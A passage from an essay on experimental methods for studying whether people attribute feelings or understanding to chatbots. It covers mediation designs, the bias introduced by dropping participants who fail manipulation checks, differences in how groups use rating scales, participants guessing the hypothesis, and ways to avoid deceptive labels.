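A better remedy is to vary the middle attribution as well. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto study how to design experiments that identify causal mechanisms, and one useful design has two parallel experiments. In one, participants see the reply with or without the sentence and decide for themselves whether the chatbot feels anything. In the other, researchers also tell participants whether it does. Suppose the sentence raises what people pay to protect the chatbot by 12 pence when they decide for themselves, but by only 3 pence when they are all told it feels nothing. Then 9 pence of the effect depends on what people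 believe about whether the chatbot feels anything.

Even this doesn't prove that the whole 9 pence came from the sentence making people attribute feeling to the chatbot. They may already have thought it felt something, and the sentence may affect people more when they think so. The design also depends on people believing what they hear. Seeing harm can itself make people attribute more pain, so some participants should rate the chatbot's feelings before they learn that they can harm it.

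### Dropping people who forget the label

Many studies ask participants at the end what the label said and discard anyone who gets it wrong. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of 931 recruits this way. That left 218 people with the human label, 268 with the AI label and 155 with no label. If about 310 people started in each group, roughly 70, 86 and 50 per cent of them remained. People were assigned to the groups at random, but the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label they saw.

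Equal failure rates wouldn't solve this, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove with an example in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. Applied to labels, the example would have three equally common kinds of reader. Warm readers always attribute feeling to the source, and forget an AI label because the reply sounds human. Suspicious readers never attribute feeling, and forget a human label because the reply sounds like a machine. Attentive readers never attribute feeling and always remember the label.

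In this example, the label affects nobody's judgement, and one third of people attribute feeling under either label. Researchers then drop the third of each group who fail the check. That leaves the human-label group with warm readers and attentive readers, and half of this group attribute feeling. The AI-label group is left with suspicious readers and attentive readers, none of whom attribute feeling. The AI label therefore seems to have cut attributions from 50 per cent to zero.

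Real failures can be just as lopsided. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons and kept all the respondents. The failure rates in two versions of the survey were similar, at 6.4 and 7.5 per cent, but women made up 25 per cent of those who failed in one version and 64 per cent in the other. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) reports a check that asked whether a news story had described economic decline or prosperity, and the answers partly reflected what people already believed about the economy. Answers to a question about who wrote a reply may likewise reflect who the reader already thought had written it.

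The safest remedy is to analyse everyone according to the label they received. This estimates the effect of showing people a label, including people who ignore it, which is what anyone deciding whether to label chatbots would want to know. Researchers can still exclude inattentive people if they test attention before showing the label, and they can use a pilot study to make the label hard to miss. The second experiment by Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, and the check excluded only 103 of 616 people.

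Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the range of results that are possible given the missing people. With the rough pass rates above, about a third of the people left in the AI-label group could be people who would have failed under the human label. Removing the highest or lowest third of that group's ratings could move its average by more than half a point, while the estimated effect of the label on shared feeling was only 0.13 points.

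*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) extends the warning to anything the treatment could have changed, even if researchers only control for it in a statistical model. For example, if a label changes how warm a reply seems, controlling for that warmth could distort the estimate of the label's effect.

### Groups that read the scale differently

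Suppose people in two countries rate how much a chatbot, a pocket calculator and a human stranger understand, from 0 to 100. The chatbot averages 34 in the first country and 45 in the second. The second country seems more generous, but the ratings for the calculator and the stranger could change that interpretation.

| | Calculator | Chatbot | Stranger | Chatbot's position between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
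| Country A | 10 | 34 | 90 | 24 ÷ 80 = 30% |
| Country B | 30 | 45 | 80 | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |

People in both countries rate the chatbot 30 per cent of the way from the calculator to the stranger. People in Country B just use less of the scale, which would also shrink the measured effects of cues there. A relevant reply that raises ratings by 16 points in Country A and 10 in Country B has therefore moved the chatbot a fifth of the way from the calculator to the stranger in both.

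The correction assumes that the two countries agree about calculators and strangers. If people in Country B really see more understanding in a calculator, the correction will hide that disagreement. Researchers should therefore use several reference sources and describe in detail how each one behaves. If they combine several questions into one score, they should also check measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying opinion answer each question the same way in both countries.

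Labels can cause the same problem within one country. A reader who rates a supposed AI 4 out of 5 for understanding may mean that it understands well for a machine. A specific question, such as whether the source would change its tone if the sister were waiting for driving test results, leaves less room for this.

People can also choose the same answer and mean different things by it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) aims to classify the mental states that may lie behind identical claims that a chatbot is conscious, partly so that future studies can test for each state separately. Someone who agrees that a chatbot feels may firmly believe it, suspect it, or be playing along. Asking how sure she is, and whether she would act differently if she believed the opposite, would help distinguish these possibilities.

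### When participants guess the hypothesis

A participant who sees "generated by AI" above a reply and then answers four questions about the author's mind can easily guess what the study is about. She may then give the answer she thinks the researchers want, or the one that makes her look sensible. Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by showing each person only one label and mixing the four questions with others about length and clarity. It also helps to give participants choices that cost them real money, because they then have to give up money to please the researchers.

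They could also measure how much guessing the study's purpose affects ratings. They would tell one random group that they expect AI labels to lower ratings, tell another that they expect labels to raise them, and tell a third nothing about what they expect. If the first two groups give similar ratings, guessing probably has little effect. It would also be useful to ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, but dropping those who guessed correctly would repeat the mistake with the label check.

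Loneliness is similarly hard to measure, because the timing of the questions can affect the answers. Asking participants about loneliness before they meet the chatbot may make them think about wanting company, but if they answer afterwards, talking to the chatbot may already have made them less lonely. Blackwell and colleagues discuss this trade-off and mention evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks, so asking well in advance doesn't completely solve the problem. Researchers can randomise when people answer and check whether the timing changes the results.

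### Experiments without false labels

To separate the effect of the label from that of the text, researchers using a crossed design have to tell some participants that a person wrote a reply when a model did. The deception does little harm when the reply is advice to an imaginary friend, and Festor and colleagues debriefed everyone afterwards. It does more harm when someone has described her own grief and taken comfort in the answer, because the debriefing takes some of that comfort away. People who learn that they were deceived in one study may also distrust the labels in the next.

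Researchers can sometimes avoid lying about who wrote a reply. People and language models both write "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard", so researchers could collect short sentences that both have produced and truthfully tell participants who wrote each copy. For longer replies, they could make two collections, one with 90 per cent AI replies and the other with 10 per cent, and include some of the same replies in both. They would show each participant replies drawn at random from one collection, tell her the true odds that a reply came from an AI, and compare ratings of the replies that appear in both collections. This method needs more participants because the odds would change their beliefs less than a plain label would.

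Testing the effect of believing that an AI feels is harder to do honestly, because nobody can truthfully tell participants that a program is in pain. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, an experiment with 394 people, the AI claimed that it could suffer, and some participants may have believed it. Researchers could instead give randomly chosen participants a real philosopher's argument that language models might feel, and give the others a real argument that they don't. Before leaving, all participants should read both arguments and learn that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. The arguments would probably shift beliefs less than the descriptions of Corion did, but participants would base what they pay on a genuine disagreement.
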